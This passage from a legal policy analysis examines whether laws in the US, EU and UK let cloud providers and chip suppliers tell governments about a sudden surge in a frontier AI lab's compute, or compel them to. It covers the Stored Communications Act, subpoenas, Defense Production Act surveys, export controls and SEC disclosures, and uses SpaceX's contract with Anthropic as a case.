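The hyperscalers serve the public, since anyone with a payment card can open an account. It is less clear whether a dedicated cluster counts as a public service, because no other customer can use it. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), UOP had given its consultants access to its internal email system and later passed their messages to a newspaper. A federal court in Illinois found that UOP didn't serve the public, so the Stored Communications Act didn't apply. But UOP did not sell email. A court would probably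 see a hyperscaler's dedicated cluster as a large order for a service it offers to everyone.

A company such as SpaceXAI has a better argument that it falls outside the Act, because renting out its own lab's former data centre looks more like a private deal than a service to the public. The argument would weaken as the company took on more clients.

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure mostly doesn't apply to chip suppliers. When Nvidia sells chips, or another company leases them to a lab, it is providing hardware rather than processing over a network. The ban also doesn't cover a data centre owner who supplies only space, power and cooling. These companies know less than a cloud provider about how a lab uses its compute, but US law gives them more freedom to report what they know.

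| Supplier | Does the Act's ban apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Almost certainly | It sells processing to anyone |
| Neocloud | Probably | It serves many customers, though a cluster built for one client is arguable |
| Company renting a whole site to a chosen client | Uncertain | It may not serve the public |
| Chip supplier selling or leasing directly | Probably not | It supplies hardware |
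| Owner of the building | Probably not | It supplies space, power and cooling |
| Lab's own parent company | Not in practice | It can consent to the release of its own records |

Some companies fit more than one row. Google rents processing to Anthropic, has sold chips that Anthropic uses and owns shares in Anthropic. Read literally, "other information pertaining to" a customer could include things Google learned as a chip seller or an investor, because Anthropic is a cloud customer however Google learned them. A narrower reading would cover only what Google knows because it runs the cloud service. The narrower reading seems more natural, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a report would have to plan for the broader one.

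In July 2024, a California appeals court narrowed the Act in a murder case where the defendant sought the victim's messages from Snap and Meta. It held that the Act does not protect users' content that a provider may also use for its own profit, for example to sell advertising. Pell and Salgado write that no other court had held anything like this, and warn that under the ruling providers could give such content to governments or anyone else.

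The ruling would probably not free a cloud provider to report a lab, even if other courts followed it. The court relied on wording that applies to content, and section 2702(a)(3) has no matching condition for records. AWS also promises to use its clients' content only to provide the service or comply with the law, so the court's concern about a second purpose applies much less to AWS.

### Could a regulation override the Act?

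In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that the department had no power to require this. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, and Litt had been the top lawyer at the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

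The proposed rule covers services that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", which closely matches the Stored Communications Act's definition of remote computing services. The same companies would therefore have had to report, within 15 days, records that the Act forbade them to disclose without legal process, consent or an emergency.

A regulation can't override a statute, and neither can the presidential orders behind this one. But the department's authority came from a 1970s emergency powers statute, so Salgado and Litt had to explain why the Act should prevail over it. Courts usually prefer a later and more specific law to an earlier and more general one, and the Act is later and more specific. Congress also never added an exception for emergencies that a president declares.

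Commerce might have avoided the conflict by telling providers to accept foreign customers only if they consented to the reports, which would have brought the disclosures within an exception. Salgado and Litt noted that the proposal didn't mention the conflict. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting provision in January 2025, and no court appears to have ruled on Salgado and Litt's argument.

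The argument also applies to domestic customers. An agency that ordered cloud providers to report surges at OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same ban, unless a statute gave it clear authority. It could still set such a rule for companies that only sell chips.

### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed a narrow exception. Their bill, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), concerns the sections of the Stored Communications Act that list exceptions for content and for records. Its sponsor is Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and its co-sponsor is John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China.

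US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips from an American cloud provider. Under a bill described in the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspected that customers linked to US adversaries were misusing their services.

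Both sponsors accept that current law impedes reporting. Gottheimer's office says companies are generally prohibited from giving customer content or records to the government. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) refers to "extraordinary legal risks" that discourage them from doing so. Sponsors have reason to exaggerate the problem their bill would solve, but their reading of the law agrees with Salgado and Litt's.

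An earlier draft, which Gottheimer had prepared for the U.S. Congress (2026) in January, would have made the Commerce Department require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and, in certain cases, pass the results to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The June bill makes reporting optional, although Moolenaar's statement still mentions a requirement to verify users.

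The bill would not cover a surge at an American lab. Its official title limits it to notifications about "specified foreign entities", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is linked to an adversary. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips likewise concerns compute for companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

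Passing the bill could even make it slightly harder to argue that a provider may report a domestic client. If Congress considered what cloud providers should be free to report and allowed reports only on customers with foreign ties, a court could infer that it meant to keep the ban for all other customers.

According to the House record, the sponsors introduced the bill on 30 June, four days after announcing it, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It doesn't appear to have moved since. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

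### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have a direct equivalent of the American ban on giving a company's usage records to the government. Their data protection laws cover information about people, so they would apply to the name of a lab's account holder but usually not to the lab's chip count. The main obstacles to disclosure there are contract and trade secret law.

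EU trade secret law is more forgiving than the American immunity. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects someone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The wording doesn't limit this protection to individuals, so a company could try to rely on it, but it would still have to point to some misconduct. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. A provider that wanted to tell the US government about a cluster in Ireland would have to check the Data Act too.

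English law comes closest to allowing a warning about a client that has done nothing wrong. Courts can excuse a breach of confidence when disclosure serves the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish leaked documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breath-testing machine. The court didn't require wrongdoing by the manufacturer, because drivers risked conviction on unreliable evidence. A supplier could argue that the public has at least as strong an interest in hearing of a dangerous acceleration in AI, and that telling one agency in confidence is a smaller breach than telling a newspaper. The supplier would need more evidence than a large order to support that argument in court.

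In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a likely danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and employers can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a report that qualifies. An engineer in a London data centre could therefore have stronger legal protection for reporting such a danger than the American company that owns the data centre.

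## Laws that can compel a supplier to inform the government

A supplier that is not allowed to volunteer a client's records may still have to hand them over if the government demands them. US officials have many ways to demand records, but they must first think to ask. A standing duty to report would require the supplier to notify the government whenever a certain event occurred, and could therefore alert it to a surge in demand that it had not suspected. Neither US nor EU law appears to place such a duty on the suppliers of an American frontier lab.

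### Criminal investigations

Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, to subpoena a company's records. A court will enforce the subpoena if there is any reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation. A chip supplier that received such a subpoena would have to hand over its orders, delivery dates and correspondence with the lab.

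Prosecutors have a harder time with cloud providers, because the Stored Communications Act also controls how the government can demand customer records. With a subpoena, they can get only a short list of details, such as the customer's name and address, when it used the service, what type of service it bought and how it paid. To find out how many chips a lab has reserved, they generally need a court order, which requires specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

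This condition rules out most early warning, since it is not a crime for a lab to triple its compute. Prosecutors who suspected a lab of lying to investors or smuggling chips might discover a surge in its compute by accident. Grand jury secrecy would then limit whom they could tell, although an exception lets them share some foreign intelligence and threat information with national security officials.

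The government doesn't have to tell the lab that it has obtained these records. The provider can tell the lab, and has usually promised to, unless a court forbids it. A judge can do so if a warning would probably lead to destroyed evidence or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

A congressional committee can subpoena a supplier without suspecting a crime, as long as the subject is one on which Congress could legislate. AI safety clearly qualifies. The Stored Communications Act may not block the subpoena, because it restricts what providers can disclose to a "department or agency" of the United States. In *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the same words in another statute did not cover the courts, and its reasoning applies to Congress too. A committee might therefore learn more about a lab's cloud use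 than the Commerce Department could.

But congressional subpoenas are slow and public. A company can negotiate over one for months, and enforcing it in court can take longer. The committee can't order the supplier to keep the subpoena secret from the lab, and its members can publish what they receive. Lawmakers outside the committees can't issue subpoenas, so a caucus has to rely on companies agreeing to talk. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one such caucus, a group of 26 House members who plan to propose AI safety bills and arrange briefings after serious incidents.

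The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The reported demands went to AI developers, but the FTC can also question other companies that hold relevant evidence, including suppliers.

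The FTC studied partnerships between labs and cloud providers under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which it can use without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) also lets the FTC order companies to file annual reports. In principle, it could order Nvidia to list its largest AI customers every year as part of a study of competition for chips. This is perhaps the closest that existing law comes to a standing duty to report, but an annual report could miss an eight-week surge. Even a one-time order takes time to produce answers, and the companies in the partnership study had 45 days to respond.

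The Stored Communications Act limits the FTC more than it limits prosecutors. The FTC doesn't run criminal investigations, so it can't obtain the court order required for detailed usage records, and a cloud provider would have good grounds to give it only basic subscriber records. The FTC can instead ask the lab itself, as it did in its study of AI partnerships.

### National security letters and foreign intelligence orders

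The FBI can demand certain records without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. A senior official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can also forbid the recipient to tell the client about the letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause harm, such as a danger to national security. The recipient can ask a court to review the ban.

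The FBI can use these letters secretly but would learn little about compute from them. The version for communications companies covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls and similar communications. It doesn't mention reserved chips, and a cloud provider could argue that renting out processors isn't a communications service. Another version covers financial records, so the FBI could learn from a bank what a lab had paid its suppliers, but only if those payments were relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation.

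The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives intelligence agencies broader powers, but only over foreign targets. Under Section 702, a special court approves a yearly programme of surveillance, and the government then sends companies written directives that compel them to help. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that the targets must be people the government reasonably believes are outside the United States. In 2024, Congress extended Section 702 to many more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, probably including data centre operators. An agency might therefore learn about a Chinese lab's work on an American cloud, but it can't target OpenAI or Anthropic under Section 702.

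Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. As of 7 December, Congress had not renewed it but might do so in a year-end package, Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. The surveillance has continued anyway. The court approved the current programme in March, and this approval lasts until March 2027 even without the statute (EPIC, *The FISA Section 702 Debate*, 2026). Directives already in effect also continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

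A different part of the same law once came closer to what early warning needs. Until March 2020, the FBI could ask the court to order any business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. Congress let that power expire, and for new investigations the FBI now has an older version that covers only transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

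### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, also lets the government question companies about the country's industrial capacity. Officials can require reports, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, regularly uses this power for surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Pentagon will survey about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back industrial 3D printing.

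The government can order a survey without suspecting a crime or a foreign plot, so the grounds for a survey suit early warning better than those for the other powers. It has to connect its questions to national defence, which is easy for AI chips. Commerce could ask a chip supplier to name every buyer of more than 50,000 AI chips and give the delivery dates for the next four quarters. The Act restricts what officials may publish from the answers but doesn't stop the supplier from telling its client about the survey.

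A survey would work less well on cloud providers. The Stored Communications Act is later and more specific than the law authorising the survey, so Salgado and Litt's argument against the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule applies here too. A provider could decline to break down its figures by customer, but it would have a much weaker excuse for withholding the total number of chips in each of its data centres, since those figures describe its own property.

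The Defense Production Act is in force as of 7 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The defence policy law of December 2025 extended it from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, then moved the date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed both chambers by large margins and became law in early September. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) shows that the government was still using the Act after its previous expiry date.

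The power to survey companies isn't among the Act's few permanent sections. If the Act lapsed, Commerce would lose its clearest authority to make chip suppliers answer such questions. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, including one in October and November 2025.

Another short extension of the Act seems likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that the White House has suggested a new stopgap bill until 31 March, which could also extend the Act, as the last one did. A pending House bill would extend the Act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It passed committee by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

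### Executive Order 14110 and the two Commerce rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to creating a standing duty for suppliers to inform the government. It had one requirement for companies that owned large computing clusters and another for cloud providers with foreign customers.

The first relied on the Defense Production Act and required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second at a single site with fast internal connections. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip.

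Such reports would have revealed at most part of the expansion by the hypothetical lab that tripled its capacity in eight weeks. If the first hyperscaler had put the lab's 120,000 extra chips in one new building, it would have had to report a cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. The neocloud's 80,000 extra chips would have fallen below the reporting threshold, as would the hyperscaler's if it had divided them between two sites. The order didn't require a cluster's owner to name the client, so officials would have known that a large cluster existed but not that it was part of one lab's surge.

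In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Every quarter, companies would tell it about any large clusters they planned to acquire or large training runs they planned to carry out in the next six months, which would have given the government up to six months' warning. They would then have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Because the duty covered the provider's own hardware rather than a customer's records, it largely avoided conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Critics argued that a law about industrial readiness didn't authorise permanent oversight of AI companies, and no court settled the question.

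The cloud requirement led to Commerce's January 2024 proposal on foreign customers' training runs. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), a provider would have had to report the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, details of the model and the customer's cybersecurity practices. It would also have had to verify the identities of its foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned them. If a customer turned out to be a malicious hacker, the government could have made the provider close the account.

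Providers already knew some of this information, such as how much capacity a customer was using. But Allison and Triolo expected them to depend on customers for sensitive details, such as how the customers tested their models for dangerous behaviour. Much of the information in a report would therefore have come from the customer, even if that customer had something to hide. The rule also covered only foreign customers, so a surge in demand from OpenAI or Anthropic would not have triggered a report.

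The two proposals had different legal foundations, which affects their current status. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the presidential instruction behind the September 2024 rule, but not the Defense Production Act itself. No final version of that rule seems to have appeared, so a future president who wanted cluster reports would probably have to restart the process.

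The identity checks in the January 2024 proposal have a better chance of surviving. They come from an order that Trump himself signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, and the 2025 revocation left that order in place. Commerce could still finalize the checks without the AI reports, but it doesn't appear to have done so by late 2026. Representative Gottheimer's draft bill of January 2026 called for similar checks, which would have made little sense if they already existed.

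Even a completed rule would face a challenge to its legal basis. Both orders relied on the 1970s emergency powers statute, and Allison and Triolo report that legal scholars were concerned that presidents were overusing it. The statute deals with foreign threats, so it would be an even weaker basis for requiring reports on an American lab with no foreign connection.

### Export controls, state laws and the EU AI Act

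Export controls make some suppliers inform the government without being asked. A company must apply for a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to certain countries, and its application names the buyer and the intended use. If an American lab planned a huge cluster in the Persian Gulf, officials could learn of it from the application before the chips shipped. The licensing process wouldn't reveal the same cluster in Texas, because a domestic sale needs no licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips wouldn't cover the lab's Texas cluster either, because it is aimed at foreign companies.

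Exporters must also keep records of their transactions for five years and show them to Commerce on request. They generally don't have to report a suspicious customer, although they may not go ahead with a sale that they know would break the rules. The export regulations do require companies to report some customer requests. A US company that receives certain requests to join a foreign boycott, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, must report them to Commerce even if it refuses.

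State AI laws mostly regulate the labs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers, and neither law requires a cloud provider or chip supplier to report a client's demand.

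In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a very large model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Operators would have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request, but not to report customers unprompted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

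The EU AI Act requires some companies to report without being asked, but the duty falls on the model's developer rather than its suppliers. Once a developer knows that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, which can then ask the developer for more information. The Act calls the developer a "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so a lab could argue that it does not cover a model used only for the lab's own research in the United States.

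### What the Constitution would allow

Congress could fill the gap with a new statute that includes an exception to the Stored Communications Act. The statute would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Lu argues that a duty to report objective usage figures would probably survive challenges under both amendments, but that inspecting content or forcing providers to judge their clients would be much riskier.

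Lu expects the third-party doctrine to leave usage figures unprotected. The doctrine rests partly on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, because the phone company recorded those numbers for its own business. The Court has since become more protective of digital information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend the doctrine to records of where a person's mobile phone had been, because they revealed so much about that person's life. A lab's chip count is far less revealing, but its training data may be similarly sensitive, since it can include confidential medical or financial information. A lab that encrypts this data has also taken deliberate steps to keep it private.

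A reporting law could also turn the supplier into an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the supplier's searches. Courts have dealt with this question in cases about child sexual abuse material, which online platforms must by law report but don't have to look for. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was acting as a private company when it chose to scan its users' files. Lu concludes that the January 2024 Commerce rule would also have been safe, because it covered only training runs that a provider already knew about. A law that made providers search their clients' training data would be harder to defend, since they don't appear to search it for their own purposes.

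Officials may need a warrant to open a client's files if a provider's software has flagged a training run as dangerous but no employee has looked at the files. Two federal appeals courts have held in abuse cases that opening files in this situation goes beyond the company's own search, while two others have disagreed. A law limited to invoices and chip counts would avoid the issue, because nobody would have to open a file.

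Suppliers have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because the law gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. A law that gave officials instant access to a cloud provider's customer accounts would probably need a similar safeguard.

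Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if doing so isn't unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report of how much compute a client used and when would pass this test. A report on whether a model could help criminals might not, because the provider would have to form an opinion about something it can't see. In that case, the courts would apply a stricter test.

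This distinction affects how Congress could define unusual demand. One law might require a report whenever a client's reserved capacity more than doubled within 90 days. Another might require a report whenever a client's growth suggested a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The first would require only arithmetic and is probably constitutional, but it would flag every lab with a successful product. The second is closer to what a government wants to know, but it would force the supplier to speculate. Lu acknowledges this trade-off between what is easy to measure and what best indicates risk. Courts may tolerate forced judgements more than Lu expects, since banks have long had to decide which transactions look suspicious enough to report.

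The government would also have to show that the danger was real, not hypothetical. Lu thinks it could easily do so for the January 2024 rule, because foreign hackers were already misusing American technology. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so a law aimed at one would have less evidence to support it.

A law that forced providers to break their own encryption would face the most serious First Amendment objection. The FBI raised a similar issue in 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could decide. Lu argues that a general order to build such tools into cloud services would probably be unconstitutional, because it would expose every customer's data to catch a few, who could add their own encryption.

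### Powers and duties as of 7 December 2026

| Power or duty | Answer or report unasked? | Does it reach a lab's usage records? | Can the supplier tell the client? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Answer | Yes from chip suppliers; only basic details from clouds | Yes, unless a court forbids it | In force |
| Court order in a criminal investigation | Answer | Yes, from clouds | Yes, unless a court forbids it | In force |
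| Congressional subpoena | Answer | Probably | Yes | In force |
| FTC demands and section 6(b) orders | Answer, though the FTC can order annual reports | Yes from chip suppliers; probably only basic details from clouds | Usually | In force |
| National security letter | Answer | Barely | Not if the FBI forbids it | In force |
| Section 702 directive | Answer | Not for an American lab | No | Lapsed in June 2026; existing approval runs to March 2027 |
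| Defense Production Act survey | Answer | Yes from chip suppliers; doubtful from clouds | Yes | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report unasked | Cluster totals and foreign training runs | Not specified | Lapsed; revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce rule of January 2024 | Report unasked | Only for foreign customers | Not specified | Proposed; AI reports have lost their basis |
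| Commerce rule of September 2024 | Report unasked | Cluster totals, not clients' use | Not specified | Proposed; its basis has lapsed |
| Export licence application | Report unasked | Orders for certain foreign sites only | Yes | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Report unasked | No; it binds labs | Not applicable | In force |
| EU AI Act notification | Report unasked | No; it binds model developers | Not applicable | In force |

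## What suppliers reveal to investors

No US law requires a supplier to warn the government about a surge in a lab's demand, but securities law requires many suppliers to publish part of what they know. A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must also file a short notice, called a current report, after certain important events. Anyone can read these filings, including officials who would otherwise need a subpoena to get the information.

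### What the rules require

Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, how much that customer paid, and which part of the business earned the money, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Because the threshold is a share of revenue, larger suppliers can leave out larger customers. The $10 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 was just over Microsoft's threshold. If OpenAI had paid $8 billion, Microsoft could have left it out. SpaceX, with revenue of $14.6 billion in the same quarter, had to disclose any customer that paid it about $1.5 billion or more.

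Companies must also publish some of their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* explains that this rule exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the company is "substantially dependent" on them. A company must also file a current report within four business days of signing or significantly changing a material contract, but ordinary contracts are generally exempt from that too. Renting out chips is ordinary business for a cloud provider, so these exemptions would generally cover its rental contracts.

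Contracted future revenue, often called backlog, can show a large order sooner than sales do, because the order counts as soon as the client signs. In September 2025, Oracle reported that its backlog had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months, and newspapers soon traced most of the increase to OpenAI. But backlog combines all of a supplier's clients, and it generally leaves out any period in which the client could cancel without a penalty. Short-term compute that a lab buys in a hurry would barely affect it.

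Companies must also describe the main risks to their business, known as risk factors. A supplier that relied heavily on income from one lab would have to warn shareholders that it might lose that income, but could do so without naming the lab or giving the size of its orders.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic didn't give a price or an end date. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months.

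Questions from SEC staff seem to have prompted at least some of SpaceX's public disclosures, possibly including the monthly fee. In a letter of 29 May, the staff mentioned "revisions made in response to prior comment 3" and gave the fee as an example.

On 28 May, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described a much shorter deal on X, a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Reuters noted that the S-1 mentioned the notice period but not a six-month lease. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, six months would be worth at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the roughly $45 billion due over the full term. Campbell, in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, argued that SpaceX should have put such details in its prospectus from the start.

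In SpaceX's updated final prospectus, dated 12 June, either side could give 90 days' notice to end the contract once the first three months had passed. That adds up to roughly Musk's 180 days, so the two accounts are compatible. The contract could last three years but guaranteed only about six months of payments. SpaceX also put the number of chips at about 325,000, nearly 50% more than Anthropic had announced in May.

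SEC staff had also asked why SpaceX hadn't published the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quotes the company's 1 June reply. SpaceX called the contracts ordinary business and denied that it depended on them, partly because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier AI compute was scarce. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX went public without filing the contracts.

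By SpaceX's reasoning, a supplier has less duty to publish a client's contract when compute is scarce, because it can easily replace the client. But a sudden order for hundreds of thousands of chips would be most worth noticing during a shortage.

SpaceX also removed a figure about its own costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that an earlier draft put the cost of building the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar calculated that Anthropic's payments would cover SpaceX's investment in under a month, but the $2.7 million figure almost certainly excludes the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would cost $6.6 billion, or about $22 million per megawatt.

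It isn't clear why SpaceX removed the figure, which would have revealed little about Anthropic's demand. Removing the figure didn't keep it secret, because companies have to release their confidential drafts before they start marketing their shares. Usvyatsky and McKenna had compared SpaceX's draft with the public version by 27 May (*Post-mortem*, 2026).

### How the contract grew after SpaceX went public

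SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since the June prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In August, it reported that "Customer B" had provided 19.5% of its second-quarter revenue. It also warned investors that its cloud customers could generally leave at 90 days' notice after an initial "number of months", which it did not specify. In its next quarterly report, on 22 October, SpaceX said Customer B's share had reached 34.5%.

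Four days later, Anthropic published its own S-1, which showed that the deal had grown. Anthropic and SpaceX had signed and amended several agreements between May and October, and Anthropic expected to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, roughly two and a half times the price in SpaceX's prospectus. According to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source when it linked Customer B to Anthropic three days after Anthropic's filing.

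In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to promptly file a notice of any material change to the contract. SpaceX filed ten current reports between the prospectus and the end of October, but none named Anthropic. If the company still considered the contracts ordinary business, it probably didn't have to file a notice.

SpaceX was silent about this rather than concealing it, and its figures still revealed some information. Customer B's payments averaged about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. A reader who remembered the June prospectus could have guessed the customer's name and worked out that it was paying more than the original $1.25 billion, but couldn't have known that the monthly bill was about to almost double again.

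SpaceX had been much quicker to disclose a deal while it was selling shares. On 5 June, it agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October, and published the terms the same day. A supplier has more reason to advertise its orders while it is trying to attract investors than after it has their money.

### Unnamed customers and blacked-out terms

Nvidia sells chips used by nearly every large lab, but its filings reveal little about any one lab. One direct customer provided 16% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia didn't name the buyer, which could have been a server maker filling orders for several clouds.

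Nvidia's sales totals are too broad to show what one lab is doing. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) splits the following quarter's data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies. An extra $5 billion of chips for one lab would add about 8% to the hyperscaler total, which few readers would notice because data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year.

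Even when a company publishes a contract, it can black out terms that it treats as private or confidential, provided they are not material. Roughly, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes this judgement itself, without needing the SEC's permission first, although SEC staff can ask for the full text.

Anthropic used this rule in the exhibits to its S-1, where "[***]" marks each omission. Rijo found that the missing terms include Amazon's capacity milestones, the price of each pod (a block of connected chips), and the revenue targets on which Google's funding depends. An investor might not need these terms, but an official could use them to judge how quickly Anthropic planned to grow.

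The SEC sometimes sees a company's plans long before the public does. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), almost five months before it published one. The SEC's letters to SpaceX became public only on 13 July, a month after the company's listing. But SEC staff review these documents to protect investors, not to look for signs of accelerating AI research, and companies submit drafts mainly when about to sell shares.

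### Whether eight weeks of unusual demand could pass unseen

The hypothetical lab that went from 300,000 to 900,000 chips in eight weeks would spend billions of dollars more each quarter. Under SpaceX's June terms, each chip cost Anthropic about $3,850 a month. The table applies that price to the lab's four suppliers. It assumes the neocloud earned $3 billion a quarter before the surge and the other three are about as large as Microsoft or Nvidia.

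| Supplier | Lab's payments per quarter, before and after | What the supplier's quarterly report would show |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperscaler | $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion | Nothing about the lab, which is far below 10% of revenue |
| Second hyperscaler | $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion | Nothing about the lab, for the same reason |
| Neocloud | $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion | An unnamed customer's share rising from 19% to 38% |
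| Chip supplier leasing directly to the lab | Nothing to $3.5 billion at most | Nothing about the lab, unless the supplier chose to mention it |

Only the neocloud would have to disclose the lab as a major customer, and its report would arrive late. Suppose the surge began on 5 January and ended on 2 March. A large listed company has 40 days after the quarter ends to file its report, so the neocloud's could appear as late as 10 May, almost ten weeks after the surge ended. SpaceX took only 22 days in October, but even at that pace the report would not appear until 22 April. The first report would also understate the change, since it would average the quiet start of January with the busy weeks after it. A surge that began in October could take longer to appear, because companies have 60 days to file their annual reports.

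Backlog could appear sooner if the surge ran across the end of a quarter. If the lab signed a five-year contract in the last week of March, a supplier that reports quickly would include the contract in the backlog it published in late April, while the surge was still going on. But the increase might not stand out at a hyperscaler with hundreds of billions of dollars of backlog.

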